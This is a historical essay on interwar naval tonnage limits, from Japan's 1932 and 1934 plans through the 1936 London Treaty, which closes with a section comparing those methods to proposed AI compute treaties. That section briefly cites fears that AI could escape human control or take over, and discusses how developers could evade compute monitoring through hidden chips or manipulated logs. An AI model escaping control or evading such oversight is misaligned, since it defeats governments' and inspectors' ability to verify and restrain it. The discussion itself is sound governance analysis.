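Japan presented its own plan that month. It distinguished "aggressive" ships from "defensive" ones and proposed the same maximum for every power in light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Heavy cruisers would displace no more than 8,000 tons. The Dominion's *Naval Strengths* (1932) reported that Britain and the United States would have twelve each and Japan ten. The plan would also have abolished aircraft carriers.

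| Type | Japan, London Treaty (tons) | Japan, 1932 plan (tons) | United States, London Treaty (tons) | United States, 1932 plan (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 108,400 | 80,000 | 180,000 | 96,000 |
| Light cruisers | 100,450 | 150,000 | 143,500 | 150,000 |
| Destroyers | 105,500 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 75,000 | 52,700 | 75,000 |
| Sum | 367,050 | 455,000 | 526,200 | 471,000 |

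Japan's tonnage in these four types would have risen from about 70% of America's to 97%, although later regional agreements could have lowered the limits. Japanese troops had occupied Manchuria the winter before, and the British and Americans would not consider the plan.

### MacDonald's draft

By March 1933 the conference was close to collapse, and MacDonald decided to offer it a complete convention with figures. He wrote it in two days at his Geneva hotel with Craigie and the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon. The naval chapter of the *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (League of Nations, 1933) abandoned the global tonnage scheme. It set no overall totals, included no right to revise a declared distribution, and proposed only to keep navies roughly as they were until the end of 1936.

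The draft would continue the Washington and London limits. France and Italy would lay down no more heavy cruisers or submarines. France could lay down another 34,298 tons of light cruisers and destroyers and Italy 27,173 tons, all to replace old ships. Each could divide its tonnage between the two types as it liked. Italy could also build one capital ship of 26,500 tons, to match the *Dunkerque*. The draft had a row of dots in place of the permitted tonnage for French submarines.

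Other navies would keep the tonnage they had reported to the League for 1932, category by category. They too could transfer tonnage freely between light cruisers and destroyers, but lost the wider freedom to transfer among surface ships that they had won in 1930. The draft also froze new states' fleets at their first stage of development, as Yugoslavia had feared. To make this easier to accept, the draft stated that it set no permanent ratio in any category, and it left later limits to a conference of all naval states in 1935.

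Italy and many small states welcomed the plan, and Admiral Pratt called its naval proposals excellent. But Germany wanted a new battleship, at least a few submarines, and more cruisers and destroyers than the draft allowed. At a meeting on 29 April, Roger Bellairs, a British naval adviser, gave the Germans no encouragement, because any addition to their fleet would upset the balance between France and Italy. The conference gave the draft a first reading, which committed nobody, and adjourned in June.

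By then the method of counting was no longer the main obstacle. The delegates had a workable scheme in 1930 and a simpler one in 1933, and they did not reopen the dispute over whether to limit total tonnage or each category separately. They failed to fill in the figures because Italy wanted equality with France, Germany wanted equality with everyone, and France would not reduce its forces without security guarantees that Britain and the United States would not give. The London Treaty also made the League's tables less urgent for the three largest navies, which already had limits until the end of 1936.

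Germany left both the conference and the League on 14 October 1933, and the conference dropped naval questions. Its steering committee adjourned for the last time in February 1935, with Table I still blank.

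## Japan's common upper limit and the end of tonnage quotas, 1934–1936

The Washington and London tonnage limits were due to expire at the end of 1936, and the powers had agreed to meet in 1935 to replace them. In May 1934 Britain invited the United States and Japan to preliminary talks in London. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, wanted to renew the treaties with the same ratios, and President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a 20% cut in tonnage over ten years. The British replied that they wanted seventy cruisers, and another 50,000 tons of destroyers if other navies kept their submarines at treaty levels. Hall records that the American delegates were "greatly surprised and shocked". Britain and the United States, the two governments that most wanted to keep the ratios, therefore disagreed about whether fleets should grow or shrink even before Japan had presented a plan.

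### One ceiling for every navy

The Japanese delegation reached London in October. The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Parleys* (1934) reported that Rear-Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto announced a "cut and dried" plan to replace the ratio system with global tonnage. This was a reversal, since Japan had supported category limits in 1927 and accepted them in 1930.

Under the plan, as Hall describes it, Britain and the United States would set a common upper limit, and every other navy could build up to it. All the powers would ideally abolish "offensive" ships, by which Japan meant battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers. Japan classed other ships, including submarines, as "defensive". If the other powers kept their battleships, Japan would insist on up to 120,000 tons of submarines, more than twice its existing limit of 52,700 tons.

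The records consistently describe a Japanese plan based on a single tonnage total. In September the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan would insist on global tonnage in any treaty limiting fleet size. British Official Wireless's *Naval Talks in London* (1934), a British official summary, described "considerable freedom inside the tonnage total". In January 1936 the Japanese still wanted "common upper limits of total naval tonnage", according to a press report, *The Naval Conference*.

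However, the freedom was only "considerable" because Japan also wanted drastic limits on the offensive types. If L is the common limit, the plan amounted to two rules:

- Each navy's total tonnage is at most L, with the same L for all.
- Its tonnage of battleships, carriers and heavy cruisers is zero or, failing that, strictly limited.

If the powers abolished the three offensive types, each could divide L freely among light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. If they only reduced the offensive types, the plan would be a global cap with extra restrictions on those types.

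Japan's demand for equal totals was separate from its demand that each navy have a single total. France had also wanted a single total for each navy, but never the same total for all. A conference could have accepted Japan's method of counting and still given Japan a smaller total.

A likely reason for Japan's change of method is that a single total would let it build more submarines, which could weaken an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Once it arrived, that fleet would rely on the ships Japan wanted to abolish.

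Britain and the United States would have had to make almost all the cuts needed for equality. Together, the Washington and London treaties allowed Britain 1,201,700 tons, the United States 1,186,200 and Japan 763,050. At the 1935 conference, Japan said it would like the common limit to be somewhat below the size of its existing fleet. Even a limit of 763,050 tons would have cut the British and American treaty totals by more than a third each and left Japan's unchanged.

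### Equal tonnage and equal security

*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* (1936) contains the fullest American reply, a statement that Davis sent to Washington on 15 January 1936. He argued that "equal armaments do not insure equal security", because a country's safety also depends on distance, coastline, bases, overseas possessions, and land and air forces. In his view, equal security could only mean that each power was superior in its own waters. A country already protected by geography would have far more than it needed for defence if its navy were as large as the others'.

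The argument was strongest in Britain's case. If each navy had 750,000 tons and Britain had to keep 300,000 in European waters, it could send at most 450,000 tons to the Far East, where Japan could have all 750,000.

It was weaker for the United States, which also had two coasts but, as British ministers recognised, could concentrate its entire fleet in the Pacific. The American difficulty was distance, and Davis argued in the conference talks that a material change in the balance would leave the United States unable to defend Alaska, the Philippines and possibly Hawaii. A Japanese admiral might have answered that a fleet able to defend the Philippines could also threaten Japan.

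Davis told Japan that differences in geography and responsibilities "necessarily dictate unequal navies". The Americans had rejected much the same argument in 1927, when Britain said it needed more cruisers than they did. That earlier rejection helps explain why the Japanese saw the principle as an excuse, though Davis may still have been right about the Pacific.

Davis did not object to free division in this statement, but Cecil's 1927 objection that it would hide what a rival was building still applied. Japan could have more than doubled its submarine tonnage without exceeding its limit.

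Davis rejected the distinction between offensive and defensive ships, which he thought depended entirely on how a navy used them. Submarines were the obvious example. At Geneva in 1932, TIME reported, Admiral Osami Nagano proposed scrapping long-range submarines, but in 1934 Japan classed submarines in general as defensive.

Japan argued for equality partly on grounds of security. Yamamoto said that equality would give each country the minimum it needed for defence without menacing anyone, whatever the length of its coastline or sea routes. Nagano, who led the delegation at the 1935 conference, argued that no navy could safely be smaller than any other, according to the press report *Naval Conference*. Neither explained how equal fleets would give equal safety to countries with very different amounts to defend.

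Japanese officials were more candid when they argued from prestige. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* (1934) reports that in September 1934 Japan's foreign minister, Koki Hirota, said his country had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to Britain's or America's. Matsudaira, the ambassador in London, also said that Japan would never build up to a common limit. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934) records his view that accepting parity in principle would make "a tremendous difference in Japan".

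The Japanese government was also under pressure at home. Captain Shimomura of the Japanese naval staff, recalling the assassinations that had followed the 1930 treaty, warned the American attaché that no delegate who signed the existing ratio could return to Japan to live. The navy's senior officers had petitioned for the end of the Washington Treaty. Under that pressure, a formal right might have mattered a good deal to the government even if Japan never used it. But if Japan really did not want a larger fleet, it could have promised not to build one, and the British decided to ask for that promise.

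### Declared building programmes

On 7 November 1934 Simon, the foreign secretary, offered Japan a compromise. The powers would recognise one another's equal status, limit the size and guns of new ships, and each make a "voluntary" declaration of what it would build over the next several years. Craigie had tried something similar with France and Italy in 1930 and 1931.

The declarations would be voluntary only in form, because the governments would negotiate them beforehand. For example, the United States might declare 100,000 tons of new cruisers and Japan 60,000. The treaty would contain no ratio, and Japan would have its equal status, but the two programmes would still be in the proportion 5:3.

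The Japanese saw this. On 19 November Matsudaira replied that his government could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". He could offer only his personal belief that Japan would choose to stay below the common limit. This was a poor answer to the British question. Hirota may have been sincere, but his government would not write his assurance into a treaty.

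The British then offered a further concession, a plan they called the "sloping line". The declarations would no longer be binding, and Japan could slowly close the gap with Britain, mostly after 1942. The British kept this from the Americans, who would not have accepted an increase in Japan's share at any date. Yamamoto and Matsudaira discussed the details without committing their government. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty at the end of 1936.

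Hall calls the British policy "the pursuit of a mirage" because it reflected the middle ground within the Cabinet more than any position Japan might accept. That seems right. The scheme also marked a large shift in Britain's position. In April 1927 Britain had refused a French compromise that made only the total tonnage binding, but by the end of 1934 it was offering to do without a binding total as well.

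### Thirty-five per cent of the British fleet

Britain accepted a naval ratio with Germany while it was giving up ratios with Japan. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German navy to about 108,000 tons and allowed it no submarines. In May 1935 Hitler publicly offered to stop at 35% of British strength. Craigie would have preferred to negotiate a declared programme. But when talks opened on 4 June, Joachim von Ribbentrop, the chief German delegate, demanded that Britain accept the 35% ratio before he discussed anything else. The Cabinet accepted it the next day, and the two governments exchanged notes on 18 June.

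The Anglo-German Naval Agreement permanently limited Germany's total tonnage to 35% of the British Commonwealth's. Germany was also prepared "in principle" to apply this ratio "to the tonnage of each category of vessel". A future general treaty could let Germany exceed the ratio in one category if it made an equal cut in others. If no such treaty provided for categories, the British and German governments would settle any variation between themselves.

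Germany could build up to 45% of British submarine tonnage. If it decided that circumstances required more, it could go up to 100% after notice and "friendly discussion". The extra submarines still had to fit within the 35% total.

| Type | British treaty limit (tons) | 35% of it (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 183,750 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 47,250 |
| Heavy cruisers | 146,800 | 51,380 |
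| Light cruisers | 192,200 | 67,270 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 18,445 |
| Total | 1,201,700 | 420,595 |

At 45%, Germany could have 23,715 tons of submarines, enough for 47 boats of 500 tons, if it gave up 5,270 tons of other ships. At 100%, it could have 105 such boats if it gave up 34,255 tons. Once the treaty limits expired, the percentages would apply to the ships Britain had, so each new British battleship of 35,000 tons would allow Germany another 12,250 tons.

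This was a mixed cap with a large allowance for submarines. In 1930 Britain had refused to allow transfers of tonnage into submarines, but it now gave Germany the right to make them and kept no veto.

Admiral Chatfield, the professional head of the Royal Navy, defended the total by noting that Japan had 64% of British strength and Germany would have 35%. Britain could therefore just match their combined 99%, and he expected to have France as an ally. The 1% margin left nothing for Italy, which invaded Ethiopia that October. It also depended on Japan staying at 64%, but Japan had just announced that it was leaving the treaty that held it there.

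Limiting Germany to 35% of British tonnage in each category was more useful to Britain than limiting only the total. In December 1934 Captain Edward King, the navy's director of plans, had concluded that the most dangerous German fleet would consist of raiders: pocket battleships, cruisers and submarines. The least dangerous would be a small copy of the British fleet, which the larger British fleet could defeat. A 35% limit on total tonnage alone would have allowed Germany to build the raiders, while the category limits pushed it towards the small copy. In 1938 a German staff officer, Commander Hellmuth Heye, reached much the same conclusion and criticised the building priorities that the agreement imposed.

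Some historians, including Joseph Maiolo, think Britain gained a good deal from this. The evidence is suggestive, but Hitler also wanted battleships for prestige and overruled the officers who asked for raiders. Germany never reached the 35% limit either, because it lacked steel, skilled workers and shipyards, so these shortages may have restrained it more than the categories did.

The agreement did not slow German building, although the British had hoped it would. Ribbentrop disclosed Germany's programme for 1934 to 1936 only after Britain had accepted the ratio. It included three capital ships, a carrier, three heavy cruisers and forty submarines. Germany meant to reach the full 35% by 1942, the earliest date the Admiralty had thought possible. In December 1938 it claimed parity with Britain in submarines, and in April 1939 Hitler denounced the agreement.

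The agreement did the most harm to the wider negotiations. Britain had set aside part of the Treaty of Versailles without consulting France, and France then refused to discuss naval limits for about six months. According to Hall, the French held that Britain had made any new agreement on European tonnages impossible.

### Japan leaves

The Second London Naval Conference opened on 9 December 1935 with the same five powers as in 1930. Japan's plan was first on the agenda. Davis proposed a 20% cut in all navies, and TIME reported that Nagano rejected it instantly. On 17 December the British again proposed limiting construction "by means of unilateral declarations", according to the Auckland Star's *Japan Objects* (1935), although Japan had officially refused the idea in October.

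Japan's one concession was to support a higher limit for Britain, because of Britain's greater responsibilities, but not for the United States. This weakened the principle of a common limit, because Japan was accepting that a country's needs could justify a larger total. The offer also looked like an attempt to divide the British from the Americans, who were by then working closely together.

On 15 January 1936 Nagano restated the proposal, the other delegations rejected it, and Japan withdrew. A Japanese spokesman, quoted in the press report *Japan Withdraws*, blamed the "adamant opposition of the other delegates". *Japan's Withdrawal*, a British Official Wireless report, described a general impression in London that the Japanese had thought too much about their own needs and too little about other people's. Nearly every naval proposal since 1921 had also put the proposing country's needs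 first.

### Size limits and notice

The four remaining powers did not try to agree on new totals. No government wanted to fix the size of its navy while the third-largest navy had no limit. The London Treaty had dealt with outsiders through its escape clause, but the main outsider then was France, and the American and Japanese fleets were still limited in relation to each other. With Japan outside a new agreement, the United States would have had to set the size of its fleet without knowing how large Japan's would be.

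Even if Japan had stayed and accepted its old ratio, the other powers would have struggled to agree on tonnage totals. France would not accept new European tonnages after the Anglo-German agreement, and Italy still wanted parity with France. In early March 1936 the British government published a rearmament programme that would increase its cruisers to seventy. Roosevelt still hoped for a reduction, though he had told Davis in November to settle for limits on individual ships if the Japanese walked out.

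The choice between global tonnage and categories did not arise in the final bargaining, because both methods required a separate tonnage figure for each navy. Limits on ship size and a duty to report new ships were easier to negotiate because they applied equally to every country. They gave no country a lower rank, so France did not have to accept equality with Italy, and Italy did not have to accept less. But neither measure restricted how many ships a country could build.

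The United States, France, Britain and most of the Commonwealth signed the treaty on 25 March 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches, which would return to 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted the change by April 1937. Carriers could displace no more than 23,000 tons and submarines no more than 2,000.

The treaty also stopped construction of heavy cruisers until 1943. New cruisers could displace up to 8,000 tons and carry 6.1-inch guns, and nobody could build anything between a cruiser of that size and a battleship of 17,500 tons. (Hall gives the upper figure as 17,000.) The Americans thus gave up 8-inch guns on new cruisers for six years, which they had refused to do at Geneva in 1927, but the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers they could have.

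The rules on notice required each government to tell the others its annual building programme within the first four months of each year, and to give details of each ship four months before laying it down. Britain had wanted declarations covering several years, but France and Italy preferred annual notice, and the British doubted that Germany or Japan would honour anything more ambitious.

A government could change its programme if circumstances changed, and could exceed the size limits if a country outside the treaty did so or if its own security required it. Hall thinks these loopholes were very large.

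The British spent the next two years bringing in other navies through separate agreements. Germany and the Soviet Union signed in July 1937, though the Soviet agreement exempted the Far Eastern fleet and allowed 16-inch guns on battleships and 7.1-inch guns on some cruisers. Poland and the Scandinavian countries signed in 1938. Italy had helped draft the treaty but refused to sign while under League sanctions over Ethiopia, and joined in December 1938.

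Japan stayed out, and Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* that when Britain asked it in January 1937 to accept a 14-inch limit on guns, it objected to a qualitative limit without a quantitative one. Matsudaira had taken the same position in 1934, when he told Simon that Japan might need to keep its freedom over types of ship. This was reasonable, because Japan could not build as many ships as the United States and its best remaining chance was to build more powerful ones. In November 1937 Japan laid down the first of the *Yamato*-class battleships, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. (Hull dates the keel about three years too early.) The Japanese government had denied rumours of such a ship in May 1936.

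The limits on battleships did not last long. The United States returned to 16-inch guns in 1937, and in 1938 the treaty powers raised the maximum displacement to 45,000 tons. Hall slightly overstates the case in concluding that the agreements of these years had no effect on what their signatories built. Britain had designed its five *King George V* battleships to the 14-inch limit and kept the smaller guns when the treaty no longer required them. Changing them would have delayed the ships by eighteen months.

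## One pool or separate limits for AI compute, 2023–2026

Since 2023 several researchers have drafted treaties to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that AI much more capable than today's could escape human control or help people make weapons. Like the naval negotiators, they have to choose what to count. Most of the drafts limit the size of a single project, rather than giving each country a total amount of computing power to use as it likes or setting a separate limit for each use.

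### Chips and operations

Compute is the processing power used to build and run AI. An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which computers adjust during training. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, mostly text. Post-training adjusts it further, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Inference is the running of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. It does not change the parameters.

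The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Drafters measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It seldom reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A chip's utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that it achieves.

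The FLOP needs a treaty definition, as the ton did, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. Two draft agreements ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP but define the unit differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Read literally, this would exclude the less precise 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers now mostly use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts either total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

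### What the drafts limit

The "global compute cap" in Miotti's title is a worldwide limit on each AI system, whereas "global" in the naval talks meant total. Countries would ban any system above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would apply to existing models too.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in their review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that other proposals differ widely on the figure. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggests a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues also note a dispute over whether a threshold should count only pre-training, or post-training and inference too.

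Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed of these drafts in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The draft sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between fifty and a hundred models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues think people can't be stopped from using those models but can be stopped from greatly improving them.

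The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Any group of linked chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives much higher figures as example thresholds for closer scrutiny: 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run.

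Limits on overall chip supply are rarer. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China could cap the number of AI chips made each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues also list chip production limits and compute-use quotas among the possible rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals and found production caps only in these two.

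| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Each AI system | 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation |
| Miotti | Each AI system | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | Each training run | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | Each training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | Each post-training run | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | Each group of linked chips | 16 H100s or equivalent | Declaration and inspection |
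| Scher and colleagues | Yearly chip production | Left to the council | Ban |

A cap on production would slow the growth of the world's supply without setting how many chips each country could have. The closest equivalent of global tonnage would be a national quota that each country could use as it liked, such as two million H100s each for the United States and China. Neither Miotti's draft nor the one by Scher and colleagues includes such a quota in its articles on training and chips.

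### A limit on each run

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since it made the powers scrap dozens of capital ships. They also cite it as a precedent for declaring assets, since the parties listed their ships and agreed to report replacements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes the treaty in a survey of how treaties end. The other comparisons between compute and warships below are inferences from the naval record, not claims by Scher and colleagues or Finke.

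The first precedent fits only loosely. The powers scrapped battleships mainly because the treaty limited their fleets, not because any one ship was too large. The ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using the larger models that already exist. Miotti's ban on possessing such models is closer to scrapping.

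A cap on the compute used in a single run is a qualitative limit, like the Washington limit on the size of a cruiser. Countries can still do as many runs as their chips allow.

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. They deliver 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 25,000 seconds, or just under seven hours.

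| Compute (FLOP) | Rule that uses this figure | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | Post-training ban in the same draft | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Training ban in the same draft | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk threshold in the European Union's AI Act | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order | 29 days |

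At this rate the country could complete more than 1,200 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A thousand models of that size are not equivalent to one a thousand times larger, just as no number of cruisers could replace a battleship. But the runs would serve as experiments, giving researchers many chances to find better methods.

Scher and colleagues partly close this gap by requiring approval for every run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could therefore refuse further runs even though the treaty sets no maximum number. This power would also help if a developer trained one model in several stages. Any further training of a finished model counts as post-training, but the articles that define and ban large runs leave open whether the compute from successive stages is added together. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be under the limit but would total nine times the limit.

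### Dividing compute by use

The proposal closest to category limitation applies to companies rather than countries. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to report how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the reports, and then accept a cap on the share used for capabilities research and development (work to make AI more capable). In their example, a company moves most of its capabilities compute to serving customers and to safety work.

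| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Programs that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year's delay is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to arrange something more durable.

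The scheme caps only one category, capabilities R&D. A company could freely move compute out of that category or among its other uses, but could not exceed the cap. The cap is a percentage, while the naval limits were fixed tonnages. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities R&D, and if it bought another million it could use 300,000. The cap slows research compared with what the company would otherwise do, but doesn't set a fixed limit on the compute used for it.

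Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would instead restrict how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes "speed limits" in American law, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used this way. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Other uses could continue, and Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would postpone a use without reducing it, much as the London Treaty postponed the last three American heavy cruisers.

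elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rate a compute cap as about as good as a delay or slightly better. A cap would slow research at once, while a delay would have more effect in the long run, so they would ideally combine the two.

Neither measure would bind another country. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. In an earlier article, *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that a domestic slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. That is a reasonable argument for starting at home, but it leaves the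 problem of countries that are not bound by the limits, which the London Treaty handled with an escape clause.

### The case for one pool

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", where excludable means that suppliers can deny it to someone. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why this is plausible for new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes an essential machine. With so few suppliers, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre.

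A national pool would also let governments keep more secrets. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a military laboratory had, but not what it was calculating. Negotiators would not have to predict which use of compute would matter most in five years. If developers found that post-training improved models more than pre-training did, a limit on pre-training would lose much of its value, but a limit on all compute would still apply. The French had made the same case for a single limit on total tonnage.

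However, the count of existing chips is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has also identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, though it limited its search to large sites and public sources.

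Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a facility near the limit of satellite detection could complete a banned run between weekly inspections of declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous projects need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail, though inspectors could still track new chips and monitor declared ones.

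Another weakness of a pool is that, even with a perfect count, it limits a country's total compute but not how much of it is put to dangerous use. A country could cut its services to the public and use every chip for training, just as a navy with a single total could give up battleships to build more submarines. The shift could surprise even a rival that knew exactly how many chips the country had.

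### The case for limits by use

Limits by use restrict the dangerous activity directly and leave ordinary services alone. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing chatbots and allow exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and other work that the treaty's technical body considered safe. They expect this to encourage countries to join, because members could go on using and making chips under supervision. Companies might accept a cap on research more readily if they could use the spare chips to serve paying customers.

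One objection to separate limits for training and running AI models is that the same chip can do both. A visitor to a harbour could tell a submarine from a battleship, but a rack of H100s looks the same whether it is training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues would rely on resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check that it was described accurately. They would also like chips to report their own use securely, but think the technology may need another two to five years of development. Under their proposal, owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors could not determine.

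Auditors might do this well enough for a company-level cap. The original website version of the reallocation plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* by Dean and Larsen (2026), would have companies log each job's chip-hours, user, model and data. It argues that the basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a reported share of 15% could really be 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%.

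The categories are also uncertain. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no definition could perfectly identify the work that makes AI more capable. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss something that speeds up AI. The naval treaties defined ships by weight and guns, which avoided the question of whether a ship was offensive or defensive. Westover and Sheffield's category is harder to define by physical measurements because it depends on the purpose and results of the work.

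The distinction between research and inference is especially weak. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly automating the work of building their successors. When a model writes code for the next model, its chips are running inference, but the result is research. A treaty that limited only training would leave that work unrestricted, along with a chatbot's answers to the public. Scher and colleagues accept that if AI could do much of this research, a treaty would have to control inference too, with more intrusive checks.

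Uncertainty about hidden chips is as much a problem for limits by use as for a single pool. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could evade almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This applies to Amodei's delay as well as to a compute cap. The advantage of a single pool is that inspectors would only have to count the chips.

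### How quickly compute changes its use

Compute differs from tonnage most in how quickly it can be moved between categories. A navy that wanted to turn cruiser tonnage into submarines had to scrap or forgo the cruisers and build the submarines, which took years. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model by running different software. The data centre with 100,000 chips in the example could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a working day.

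This makes notice much less useful. A navy that broke the notice rule in the League's draft convention would have had an unfinished ship in a dockyard for many months. A country could promise six months' notice before moving chips into training, but if it broke that promise, the model might exist before anyone noticed. Rivals could not respond by building escorts, and a developer could copy the finished model to another computer, unlike a cruiser.

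Even a small transfer allowance could matter. Suppose a country may use 150,000 of its million chips for training, and may exceed that limit by 10%. At 40% utilisation, the extra 15,000 chips would deliver 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days. The same percentage in the London Treaty gave Britain at most three extra light cruisers. A mixed cap on compute would therefore need a separate limit on the size of each run.

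It would also need a stated period, because a ship remains a cruiser all year while operators can switch a chip to a different job every hour. If the country in the example could never use more than 150,000 chips for training at once, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 days. If it only had to keep training to an average of 15% of its chips over a month, it could use all million chips and finish in three days. It would do no more training over the month, but rivals would have much less time to react.

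Hardware can slow the switch from inference to training. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A treaty could require slow cables in data centres that serve the public, so that the owner would have to rewire the building before training a large model there. This would make a data centre more like a particular type of ship. But the restriction would stop working if researchers learned to train models over slow connections, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into such methods.

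### The falling cost of a given ability

Each FLOP also yields more capability every year as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Warship design improved too, but nobody expected a 10,000-ton cruiser to gain that much fighting power in three years.

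Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that this is a serious problem for compute limits. Kaplan (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The LessWrong commenter backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) noted that the figure includes post-training and called it bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. The 10,000 chips that a satellite might miss could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months.

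The word "most" weakens the disclosure as evidence, because Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Even 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Their ban would stop anyone from repeating such runs, but future models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might still be unsafe.

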